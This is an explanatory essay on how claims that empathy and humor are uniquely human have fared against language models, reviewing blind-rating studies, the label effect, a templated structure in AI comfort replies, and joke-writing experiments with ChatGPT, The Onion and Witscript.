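# Claims that an ability is uniquely human: how they have fared against AI, and what evaluators can learn

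## What does it mean to call an ability uniquely human, and who has done so?

To call an ability uniquely human is to claim that machines lack it and, usually, that they always will. People have made this claim since the first computers, about writing poetry, being funny, comforting the sick and changing other people's minds. Governments plan the training of doctors and nurses around such claims, and career advisers use them to tell students which skills will stay valuable.

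Language models have made many of these claims testable. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of answers, turns this text predictor into a system that replies to questions. Developers don't write rules for tasks such as consoling a patient or telling a joke.

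Health Education England's *Preparing the healthcare workforce to deliver the digital future* (2019) urges staff to focus on "the essential human skills that AI and computers cannot achieve", and gives collaboration, leadership, reflection, compassion and empathy as examples. The report is usually called the Topol Review, after the American cardiologist Eric Topol, whom the British health secretary invited in 2017 to lead a review of how technology would change the work of National Health Service staff over the next two decades. The claim appears in the chapter on education, which offers no test of it and supports it only with a reference to a 2018 journal article on the doctor in the age of AI.

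Six years later, in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed fifteen studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of language models and health workers. In thirteen of them, at least one model scored higher than the professionals by a statistically significant margin. The other two, both in dermatology, favored the doctors. Pooling the studies with usable data, they estimated that the models' average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

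They also quote the Topol Review, but write that AI cannot "replicate" the skills, where the chapter has "achieve". The slip is small, but the two verbs suggest different claims. A machine that writes equally comforting letters has arguably replicated the skill, but it is harder to say whether it has achieved it.

### How the numbers come about

Almost all of these studies use blind ratings, in which people judge work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. Researchers take a real question, such as a patient's email to a clinic or a post on an online health forum, along with a professional's reply, and have a language model answer the same question. Raters then see both replies without names and typically score each one for empathy from 1 to 5. Raters who dislike machines can't mark a reply down for its origin unless its style reveals it.

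A blind rating of this sort measures how a text strikes a reader, so the result depends on who the reader is. In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues collected, the raters were doctors, students, laypeople or patients acting as proxies, never the person who had asked the question. They judged only the written words, without tone of voice or touch.

The 0.87 is a standardized mean difference. One study scores empathy from 1 to 5, another from 1 to 10, and nobody can sensibly average the raw gaps. So analysts first divide each gap by the spread of the scores:

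$$d = \frac{\text{average score of the models} - \text{average score of the people}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. A result of 0 means the two groups' averages are equal, and a result of 1 means they are one standard deviation apart. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a difference of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen reply from a model would score higher than a randomly chosen reply from a professional about 73% of the time, which is a large gap but leaves plenty of overlap between the groups.

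The figure depends on who was in the comparison. Doctors answering strangers for free on a forum may do worse than they would with their own patients. The figure is also an average over studies whose results varied widely. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for that average, runs from 0.54 to 1.20, and by the usual statistical measure about 97% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The result of a new study with different doctors and questions could easily fall outside the interval.

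### Three readings and two strengths

Whether any of this counts against the Topol Review depends on what its sentence means. The claim that machines cannot be empathic could be an output claim, which says that no machine will produce work of a given kind that is as good as people's. In this case, no machine would find words that comfort people as well as a good nurse's words do. It could also be a process claim, which says that no machine will do the thing in the way that counts, for instance with feeling or understanding. A machine's words may then soothe people but have no fellow feeling behind them. There is also a preference claim, which says that people will always want the thing from a human, however good the machine's version is.

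A writer can make a process claim without making an output claim. *The AI will see you now*, The Economist's review of a book by Topol, says that a machine could never truly develop the shared humanity that helps patients heal, but that this humanity could perhaps be faked. Other writers shift between the two claims. *Empathy in the Age of AI*, an essay in Sensible Medicine, locates the deeper forms of empathy in moral attention and a willingness to be changed by a patient's reality, and holds that these cannot be automated. It adds that if current measures show no human advantage, the measures are at fault. This is a process claim, and blaming the measures gives a reason to dismiss unfavorable blind ratings. But a few lines later the essay refers to forms of empathy that "no machine can simulate". A simulation reproduces the output without the process, so this is an output claim, and blind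 ratings do bear on it.

Pure preference claims are rarer than one might expect. The interview study *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* reports something close to one. Its participants did not want the doctor to disappear from the consultation room, and some would forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's. But they explained this by saying that only a doctor can properly assess a patient's situation and values. Their preference therefore depends on a belief about ability, and might fade if they stopped believing it. A buyer who wants a hand-knitted sweater while knowing that a factory-made one is neater has a purer preference.

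Each reading needs different evidence. Blind ratings suit output claims. To test a preference claim, researchers have to tell people which version came from a machine and see which they choose. Process claims have no agreed test, because people disagree about what would show that a machine feels or understands anything.

The claims also differ in strength. Some amount to "not yet". Frey and Osborne (2013), for example, judged in *The Future of Employment* that computers were unlikely to take over creative and social work "over the next decade or two", a prediction that anyone can check once that period ends. Others amount to "never", like the reviewer's remark about shared humanity. A single successful machine can refute a "never" claim about output, but the claim can't be proved, however many machines fail. A "not yet" claim comes true if no machine succeeds within the stated period, and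 a later success doesn't count against it.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's list

The best-known early statement comes from Jefferson (1949), a British brain surgeon, in *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. He would agree that "machine equals brain" only if a machine wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had done so.

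Jefferson is making a process claim, so even many good machine sonnets would not refute it. The rest of the passage, which the publisher O'Reilly reprints, makes this clear. Jefferson granted that a machine could signal an emotion artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance", but he thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves (the glass tubes in computers of the day) fuse. His claim opens with "not until", but by the next sentence it has become "never".

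*Can Machines Think*, an early philosophical article that cites the lecture, extends the point to speech. If a machine kept repeating that it had toothache, people would not give its words the significance they give a person's. They might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

Others at the time wanted something they could test. In October 1949 Jefferson, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Max Newman and the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi took part in a seminar whose rough notes survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Newman argued there that logic could not settle the question of minds and machines. He said the question had to rest on a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new, which people should investigate by experiment. He asked, for example, whether a machine could produce Kurt Gödel's original paper, which proved that no consistent, mechanically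 checkable set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic. Novelty in this sense can be judged from the output, because anyone competent can read the paper and see whether the idea is there.

The next year Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, collected claims of this kind to answer them. People who make these claims accept that machines may well be made to do everything mentioned so far, but say that no one will ever make one do X. His long list of examples of X includes being kind, having initiative, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, making someone fall in love with it, and doing something really new. Turing rejected all these claims and attributed them to people's experience of the limited machines they had seen.

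Every item is something a machine will supposedly never do, but some items concern the machine's output and others the process behind it. Enjoying strawberries and cream is entirely a matter of process, since eating and praising them would not show that a machine enjoyed them. Making someone fall in love with it depends only on output, because the evidence lies in the other person. Kindness and humor can be understood either way, which is partly why people still argue about them. For example, someone who says a machine will never have a sense of humor may mean that it will never make an audience laugh or that it will never find anything funny.

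Turing's sample test conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* touches on two things machines supposedly cannot do, write poetry and make mistakes. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness, who may be a person or a machine, declines, saying they never could write poetry. Plenty of people would say the same. When then asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

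### Frey and Osborne's list, and the advice that came after

For six decades, mostly scholars argued over these claims. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, then gave them numbers that employers and newspapers could use. They estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to computerization, and placed 47% of US employment in the high-risk group. They argued that "engineering bottlenecks" protected the rest, and measured these bottlenecks with nine variables from a US Department of Labor database of occupations.

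Three of the nine concern hands and bodies, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Two stand for creative intelligence: originality, which the database defines as coming up with unusual or clever ideas, and knowledge of the fine arts. The other four stand for social intelligence: social perceptiveness (being aware of others' reactions and understanding the reasons for them), negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. The list of what computers would find hard therefore includes empathy, creative work and persuasion.

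As an example, they wrote that a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's to make a subtle joke, and some way of measuring how subtle its jokes were. They thought this possible in principle, and noted that producing novelty is not particularly difficult. The main obstacle they saw was that someone would have to state our creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. On social abilities, they pointed out that the machines of the day could not pass for human even in text-only conversation. The chat programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in doing so, had so far failed to convince the judges.

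These claims are all about output, and all are of the "not yet" kind. Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could do the work, not whether it would feel anything. Their horizon of "a decade or two" ends somewhere between 2023 and 2033, so the earliest date for judging their forecast has only recently passed.

The list was also a premise of their study, not a finding. They drew the bottlenecks from the research literature and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They and a group of machine learning researchers then labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and they trained a statistical model to extend those labels to all 702. When they held back half of the labeled jobs as a check, the model's predictions of the hand labels scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That shows the experts' judgments were consistent with the nine variables,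 but it isn't evidence that the experts were right about persuasion or jokes.

Such qualifications tend to get lost when a claim is repeated. In their own *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, Frey and Osborne asked what humans are "still good for" and answered creativity and social intelligence. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its summary *the 702 jobs at risk of being replaced by robots* (2013), applied the time frame of a decade or two to the jobs at risk. It gave no date for the tasks that are "non-susceptible to computerisation", a term Frey and Osborne also use, and it told workers to acquire creative and social skills. Two years later, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours passed the finding on to its readers in *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015), which puts jobs that rely on creative or social intelligence in the lowest risk group. Readers choosing a career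 that may last forty years could assume that a forecast for the next twenty is permanently true.

Professional advice of this sort has continued since language models became widely known. *Navigating the new frontier*, a 2026 survey of the skills that stroke specialists will need as AI enters their work, describes empathy, compassion and the human touch as "qualities that AI can augment but never fully replace". The surrounding passage says that AI cannot hold a patient's hand, provide comfort or understand a single patient's story. The first claim is true of AI that has no hand, but a robot might change that. The second is an output claim, which one could check by asking patients. The third could be a process claim in Jefferson's sense, or it could mean only that AI will miss things in the story that a good doctor would catch.

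## Can a language model be as empathic as a person?

The first well-known comparison appeared within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Ayers, Poliak, Dredze and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer strangers for free. They gave the questions to ChatGPT and had clinicians rate both sets of answers blind. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of their evaluations, according to a later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

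The ratio of ten to one depends on the cutoff, since it counts only answers that scored 4 or 5 out of 5. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these percentages imply that the two averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. Howcroft and colleagues calculate a gap of 1.91 for the same study, the second largest in their pooled analysis. At their average gap of 0.87, a model would reach the cutoff about 21% of the time if doctors reached it 4.6% of the time.

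The doctors were also a weak comparison group, since they seem to have written in a hurry. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reused 65 of the questions. Student coders who did not know that a chatbot was involved rated the doctors' answers as far more rushed than ChatGPT's (2.42 against 1.11 on a three-point scale). Some of the doctors' answers were still warm. One 28-year-old had read that people with an untreated narrowing of the aorta live to 35 on average. The doctor explained that the figure came from people who never get treated, and added "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT called the person's anxiety understandable, explained the condition and suggested seeing a mental health professional.

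### How large the gap is, and where it closes

The individual results that Howcroft and colleagues averaged are more informative than the average. In five of the pooled studies, which used questions from public forums, the models' advantage ranged from 0.80 to 1.91. In only two of the fifteen studies did professionals reply to their own patients with access to their records. The model had an advantage of 0.48 in the internal medicine study, while the doctors had an advantage of 0.99 in the dermatology study.

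Only one study used a validated empathy scale, meaning one already tested for reliability and for whether it measures empathy. It compared ChatGPT with neurologists and found a difference of 0.15, but it used only four patient emails. The other studies used their own measures, most of which were a single question. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias serious in six of the fifteen studies and moderate in the rest.

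These studies are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. For example, the dermatology study tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 averaged an advantage of 0.51 across four studies, with a confidence interval that included zero, while its successor GPT-4 averaged 1.03 across nine. Still, the two studies that compared a model with patients' own doctors are better evidence about that comparison than the forum results.

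Another exception is *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, in which a panel of patients rated replies from a chatbot and from doctors to messages from people with cancer. For questions about patient education, both had a median empathy score of 4 out of 5, but the upper quartile was 5 for the doctors and 4 for the chatbot.

Psychologists have pooled their own experiments and found a smaller but very consistent advantage for AI. The meta-analysis behind Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and colleagues (2026), *AI-Generated Empathy*, covers 19 results, all in favor of AI, with an average difference of 0.54. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI reply would beat a random human one about 65% of the time. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite this figure and found differences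 of 0.37 to 0.45 themselves. The human writers in their study had psychology degrees or similar training and were told to give the best empathic response they could.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line, chosen because they had more practice at comforting others. The volunteers and GPT-4 wrote replies to ten short first-person accounts, half of them happy and half sad. Blind raters scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale and preferred them 74% of the time. GPT-4's advantage was larger for the sad accounts.

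The volunteers were less elite than the word "expert" suggests. They had trained for telephone calls, not letters, and raters in a side comparison found their replies no more compassionate than those of five laypeople whom the researchers had picked as the best of ten.

All these tests use a single reply to a single message, whereas *HEART* (2026) places the reply in the middle of a conversation. People and models each wrote the next message in 300 dialogues with someone seeking support. Raters who didn't know which message came from a model preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. In twenty of the dialogues, the person seeking support was angry, skeptical or resistant to help, and there the best models only matched people. People more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models kept reassuring and solving problems.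 Twenty dialogues is a small sample, and some of the test's creators work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second in the ranking.

### The label effect

Telling raters that a text came from an AI, or from a person, changes their ratings, and this change is the label effect. Ruben and colleagues separated it from the effect of the text itself by telling some raters the truth and others a falsehood. Each of 1,454 people read one forum question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The average empathy ratings were:

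| Real author | Raters believed a doctor wrote it | Raters believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's responses scored about one point higher than human-written responses with the same label. Labeling a response as AI-written rather than human-written lowered its score by 0.25 to 0.35 points, but ChatGPT still led by 0.72 points when both were labeled honestly.

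Honest labels had a larger effect in the crisis-line experiment, where they cut GPT-4's lead in compassion from 0.83 points to 0.38 and the share of choices in its favor from 74% to 62%. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the participants themselves received the replies. There, honest labels canceled the AI's advantage, and participants felt equally heard by the AI and by people.

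Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply to the participants' own emotional situations, and the researchers varied only whether they said a person or an AI had written it. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a person had written them. Some suspected, without being prompted, that the person had used AI, and this also lowered their ratings.

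The effect came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense if readers take the words seriously. A reader who believes that machines have no feelings will think "My heart aches for you" is false when a machine writes it, though a machine's summary of why someone is upset can be as correct as a person's. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests another explanation, that people value empathy partly because the person offering it gives something up, such as the hour a friend spends listening.

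Participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies also consistently chose a person over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement. *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same preference even when people had to wait for the human reply. These findings support the claim that people prefer empathy from a human, at least today.

### The template

The models get their high ratings with a fairly fixed recipe. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 290 human and 303 model replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and marked which phrases served which purpose. They distinguished ten tactics:

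- expressing one's own emotion (X)
- paraphrasing what the person said (P)
- validating their feelings (V)
- empowering them with praise or encouragement (E)
- reappraising, or putting the situation in a different light (R)
- giving advice (A)
- giving information (I)
- disclosing something about oneself
- offering to help
- asking questions

Each reply then becomes a string of letters, in which they could search for patterns. The best template they found was:

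`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

A question mark means that the item may appear once or not at all. A plus sign means one or more tactics from the bracket, in any order. Suppose someone writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time and can't face telling their family. An invented reply in the models' manner shows how the template works:

| Sentence | Tactic | Part of the template |
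|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to hear that. | Emotional expression | `X?` |
| Failing again after all that practice sounds crushing. | Paraphrasing | `[PV]+` |
| Anyone would feel embarrassed. | Validation | `[PV]+` |
| You could ask the examiner which mistakes mattered most. | Advice | `[AIP]+` |
| Many people pass on a later attempt. | Information | `[AIP]+` |
| Three bad mornings don't make you a bad driver. | Reappraisal | `[VXER]+` |
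| You've shown real determination. | Empowerment | `[VXER]+` |
| Perhaps tell one person you trust first. | Advice | `[AIP]+` |

The reply omits the optional third item and stops before the last two brackets. It still counts as a match because the shorter version of the template covers all of it.

By this rule, the template fits 83 to 90% of the replies from each of the three models and 40% of the replies from the writers with psychology training. In the model replies it fits, it accounts for 85 to 92% of the tactics. Because the researchers had built the template on these replies, they also tested it on 1,000 new posts and three newer models. It fit 60 to 83% of the newer models' replies, but only 6% of the top-voted human comments.

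A friend might have answered the failed driver differently: "I failed four times, and my brother drove me to work until I was 26. What did they get you on?" Here the friend discloses something personal and asks a question, and the template includes neither tactic. The models in the first set rightly never disclosed anything about themselves, and they asked questions in at most 11% of replies. In the second set, 68% of the Reddit commenters shared a story or feeling of their own.

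Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. The researchers compared each model with many different people, and any one person may have habits too. The models also had to write as peer supporters in 100 to 150 words, while the paid writers had to write as a close friend but could choose the length. But six models from three developers follow much the same outline, which suggests that current development methods tend to produce it.

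More recent models also repeat themselves. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, comfort a troubled conversation partner many times. The researchers measured how far each message was in meaning from the most similar message by another supporter. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.20, while a random sample of people averaged 0.44. People whose conversations ranked in the top tenth for empathy were also more alike than the random sample, scoring 0.35 to 0.38, so some of the models' sameness may come from comforting well.

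In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares the models to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. The average guess is more accurate than most individual guesses because the errors cancel out. Thornton thinks a model similarly blends a vast number of human attempts at comfort, which removes the clumsy parts. That would explain why the replies are both good and so alike.

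Replies that follow the template nearly always validate, so they will also validate people who are wrong or who are talking themselves into something dangerous. Raters who see one reply to one sympathetic post have little chance to notice this problem.

### Recognizing a feeling, sharing it and caring about it

"Empathy" covers several abilities, and the evidence differs for each. The psychologist Mark Davis and coauthors, whose work the same article describes, distinguish perspective taking, vicarious affect and compassion. When a colleague sends a curt email out of worry about a sick child, working out the reason is perspective taking, becoming anxious too is vicarious affect, and wanting to relieve the colleague is compassion. A good doctor may have a lot of perspective taking and compassion while limiting vicarious affect.

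Tests of the first ability have right answers, and models do well on them. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier, a multiple-choice test that describes situations and asks what the person in them feels. GPT-4o got 80% right, while Australian psychology students had averaged 71%. On a test using photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and master's students 67%, though that difference could be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 40%. Three models also got perfect scores on stories about white lies and double bluffs, but the human scores came from children aged twelve and under.

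To measure the sharing of feelings, Williams and Rosman used the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they have certain emotional responses to others. GPT-4o scored 14, while psychology students scored about 45. Williams and Rosman take the gap as a sign that models lack real emotional experience.

The scores can't show how empathic the models are. The questionnaire has sixteen statements and a maximum score of 64. Half of the statements describe indifference and are scored in reverse, so answering "never" to every statement gives 32. GPT-4o scored well below that, and five of the models scored 0. Either the models described themselves as actively callous, or the scoring counted disclaimers and missing answers as zeros, which seems more likely.

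Even a cleaner result would be hard to interpret. A person who fills in such a form thinks back, more or less honestly, over episodes in their own life. A model's answer depends on the text it learned from and on how its developers trained it to describe itself. Developers who wanted a model to report tender feelings could train it to do so, and its score would rise whether or not anything else about it had changed. A high score would therefore be no better as evidence of feeling than a low score is as evidence of its absence. (Whether empathy requires feeling in the first place is a separate argument.)

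Questionnaires of this kind do not even predict how well people comfort others. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people fill in two of them and then console a chatbot that played someone in trouble. The questionnaire scores explained at most 0.4% of the differences in how much empathy people expressed. After their conversations, 87% of participants believed they had clearly shown understanding, but the grades given by language models supported this in only 9% of cases. Human raters ranked a sample of the conversations in much the same order, so the grades did not just reflect biases specific to the models. Many people seem to feel empathy without putting it into words, which helps explain why a fluent model can outperform them so easily. Brief feedback from an AI coach improved participants' replies considerably, so at least part of the problem was technique.

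Compassion is the hardest of the three to judge from a letter, because people show it mainly through what they do afterward. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first set, the models offered to do something for the person in at most 11% of replies. A chatbot can't drive anyone to the hospital or look after their children, so it has little to offer except more conversation.

### Voice, long acquaintance and results

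There is little evidence on spoken comfort. Howcroft and colleagues, whose search ended in November 2024, found no study that compared the empathy of a model's voice with a health worker's. One system read its answers aloud to patients, but the raters scored the transcript. This gap matters because telephone calls make up about a quarter of appointments with British general practitioners. Speech also brings its own problems. *HEART* cites evidence that a half-second delay can make a spoken reply seem less attentive, and some of the models it tested took more than ten seconds to begin.

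Long relationships raise a different difficulty, because a rater sees the template once, while someone who confides in a chatbot every night will see it hundreds of times. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern, though they add that a model with a memory of its user might learn to vary it. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Ong worries that people who always turn to an agreeable machine won't learn to handle trouble themselves or to tolerate friends who disagree. Experiments that last a few minutes can't show whether this happens.

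A bystander's high rating of a model's empathy isn't evidence that the person receiving the reply ends up better off. An awkward reply containing a hard truth may do more good than a smooth one. Still, patients of empathic health workers tend to have less pain and anxiety, so a model that comforts well might plausibly help in the same way. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2025 clinical trial in which a generative AI therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it doesn't show whether a human therapist would have helped more.

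## Can a language model be funny?

Researchers who study computer humor have long called humor "AI-complete", meaning that it is at least as hard as building a machine with general, human-level intelligence. Winters (2021), in *Computers Learning Humor Is No Joke*, cites four earlier works that take this view and agrees with them.

The argument starts from how jokes work. In one of Winters's examples, two fish are in a tank, and one tells the other to man the guns while it drives. The listener pictures an aquarium, notices that guns don't belong in one, and then remembers that a tank is also a military vehicle. The writer of such a joke has to predict what listeners will assume, and hide the second meaning well enough to surprise them but not so well that they miss it. That could take almost anything people know about language, the world or each other.

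The claim is that a machine would need human-level intelligence to have a complete sense of humor. This doesn't rule out funny machines, and a program that writes one kind of joke well doesn't refute it, because the claim covers every kind. Winters also predicts that for the foreseeable future people will "likely still have the last laugh". Blind ratings can test this prediction because it is a "not yet" claim about output.

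### Early programs, and ChatGPT's 25 jokes

Most of the early results that Winters reports fit the prediction. JAPE, a program from 1994, filled in hand-written templates to make riddles such as "What's green and bounces? A spring cabbage." Children found the most comprehensible ones as funny as published jokes, but JAPE could write only punning riddles. A 2013 program wrote jokes of the form "I like my coffee like I like my war: cold." People found these funny 16% of the time, compared with 33% for human-written jokes of the same form. In 2020, people found 9.4% of the best system's satirical headlines funny, compared with 38.4% of headlines from The Onion, a satirical publication.

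ChatGPT at first seemed to do little to weaken the claim that humor is uniquely human. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) describe humor as one of the few capabilities that had so far seemed "reserved for human individuals". They prompted ChatGPT about a thousand times to tell a joke and got 1,008 jokes. More than 90% were the same 25 jokes, all of which already existed. Four of those, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a math book and atoms, made up half the total.

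The experiment shows that ChatGPT had a small default repertoire, but it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT could write a new joke. ChatGPT received each request in a new conversation, in one of ten wordings that asked only for a joke. A person with no memory of the previous requests might also tell the same favorite every time. When Jentzsch and Kersting named a subject, they got more varied jokes of mixed quality. In one that roughly works, a physics student leaves a lab partner because there was no chemistry. Another response, about a cat that puts its paw in the air to catch a snowflake, isn't a joke.

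### Against amateurs and The Onion

Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 more specific tasks and compared it with people. There were three kinds of task, with three prompts each:

- turning an acronym, such as C.O.W., into a funny phrase
- filling in a blank, such as the name of a lesser-known room in the White House
- finishing an insult, for instance telling a friend who sings terribly what it was like to listen

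The researchers paid 105 Americans from an online work platform $2.58 each to write one answer to each of nine prompts, and had ChatGPT write twenty answers to each prompt. Another 200 people then rated a random selection of the answers from 0 to 6, without knowing the source of each one.

ChatGPT's jokes averaged 2.63 and the people's 2.20, both below the middle of the scale. ChatGPT did better than 63% of the writers at filling in blanks, 73% at acronyms and 87% at insults. Of the raters, 69.5% scored ChatGPT's jokes higher on average, and 26.5% scored the people's higher. Each rater scored 27 jokes from each source, and over that many jokes even a modest difference in quality shows up in most raters' averages, so the 69.5% doesn't mean that a ChatGPT joke would beat a person's 70% of the time.

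So ChatGPT 3.5 was funnier than most people who write jokes to order for a few dollars, but its success may not extend to longer forms. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compared stories by people and twelve models. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.3 for humor, significantly worse than the human writers, while the best model scored 6.5. But each model received only ten humor ratings.

In a second study, Gorenz and Schwarz compared ChatGPT 3.5 with professionals. They showed it the 50 latest headlines from The Onion's local news section and asked for 20 more in the same style. Then 217 students rated a mix of headlines from ChatGPT's 20 and from 20 of the 50 real ones. The Onion's headlines averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT's 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated headline, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

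This is good evidence that the two sets of headlines were close, but not that they were equal. The figures are compatible with The Onion leading by almost 0.3 points. More students preferred The Onion's headlines (48.8%) than ChatGPT's (36.9%), and if the students had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. ChatGPT also had the advantage of imitating a style that The Onion's writers had invented. But The Onion had chosen its headlines for publication, while nobody had picked out ChatGPT's best.

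### Eight jokes in a comedy club

A test of Witscript, a joke-writing program, replaced ratings with laughter. Witscript combines an OpenAI language model with joke-writing procedures that a professional comedy writer, its developer, worked out by hand. The test went as follows:

1. The developer and a fellow researcher chose eight news headlines, which the developer edited into one-sentence topics. One was that scientists are studying whether astronauts could turn rocks into food.
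2. A longtime joke writer for a well-known American late-night show had three days to write jokes on these topics. The developer had the same time to generate jokes with Witscript.
3. For each topic, the writer submitted the joke they thought would get the most laughter, and the developer did the same for Witscript.
4. The comedian Mike Perkins, who didn't know where each joke came from, told one joke per topic to an audience of 35 in North Hollywood. Four were Witscript's and four the writer's. A month later he told the other eight to an audience of 15.
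5. The researchers plotted the loudness of each laugh over time and measured the area under the curve, in decibel-seconds. A laugh that stays at 50 decibels for two seconds scores 100.

In front of the larger audience, the jokes scored as follows:

| Topic | Source | Laughter (decibel-seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning rocks into food | Witscript | 241 |
| Death of a *Star Wars* stuntman | Writer | 231 |
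| False political ads | Witscript | 101 |
| Leak on the space station | Writer | 79 |
| Ocean deep inside the Earth | Writer | 60 |
| Virtual dog leash | Witscript | 53 |
| British children's diet | Writer | 46 |
| Things to buy for a kitchen | Witscript | 25 |

The averages were almost equal with the larger audience. With the smaller one, the writer's jokes averaged 99 and Witscript's 66, but the researchers found no significant difference in either set. They concluded that an AI system can perform at a professional's level in this kind of comedy.

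Laughter is arguably a better measure than a rating, since jokes are meant to make people laugh. But the experiment can't show that Witscript was as funny as the writer. The researchers set out to reject the hypothesis that none of Witscript's jokes would do better than any of the writer's, so one Witscript joke that beat one of the writer's was enough to reject it.

To see how easy this is, suppose the two sources are equally funny. Witscript's four jokes are then equally likely to take any four of the eight places in the ranking, and the number of ways to choose four places is

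$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 70$$

Witscript's jokes take the bottom four places in only one of the 70 arrangements, so an equally funny program would pass the test 69 times out of 70, as it should. But a much worse program would usually pass too. If the writer's joke beat the program's in three out of four match-ups, and laughter at each one's jokes followed bell curves of equal width, the program would still pass about 87% of the time.

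The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence. Each set compares only four jokes from one source with four from the other, so the test the researchers used can reach the usual 5% threshold only if every joke from one source beats every joke from the other.

The researchers defended their small sample by pointing out that the computer Deep Blue played only six games against the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But a weak chess player almost never beats a champion, so even one win is strong evidence of skill. In comedy, a mediocre joke can easily get a bigger laugh than a professional's, for instance because it has a better topic. Both audiences laughed most at the joke about rocks, 241 for Witscript's and 236 for the writer's.

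A professional comedy writer chose the program's jokes, so even a convincing tie would have been partly the writer's achievement. JAPE's best riddles were also as good as some published jokes, long before anyone thought machines were close to human-level intelligence. An occasional win over a human joke therefore can't show whether humor in general is AI-complete.

### Against people's best work

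Wu, Weber and Müller (2025), in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, had people and GPT-4o write captions for well-known meme pictures, on the themes of work, food and sports. Some people worked alone and others had help from GPT-4o. A separate group of 98 people rated 150 memes from each source. The memes GPT-4o made alone scored highest on average for humor, creativity and how likely people were to share them. The advantage came mainly from memes about work, and the differences for food and sports were not significant.

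Most of the four funniest memes, however, came from people working alone. This doesn't conflict with the average ratings, which reflect typical memes rather than the rarest successes. But four memes are weak evidence, because chance alone would have given people working alone at least three of the top four places about one time in nine.

Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* quotes the AI researcher Ethan Mollick as saying in response to the study that "the meme Turing Test has been passed". The article points out that the study didn't test whether people could tell AI-made memes from human-made ones. The people GPT-4o beat were also ordinary internet users, who had at most five minutes per picture to think of captions.

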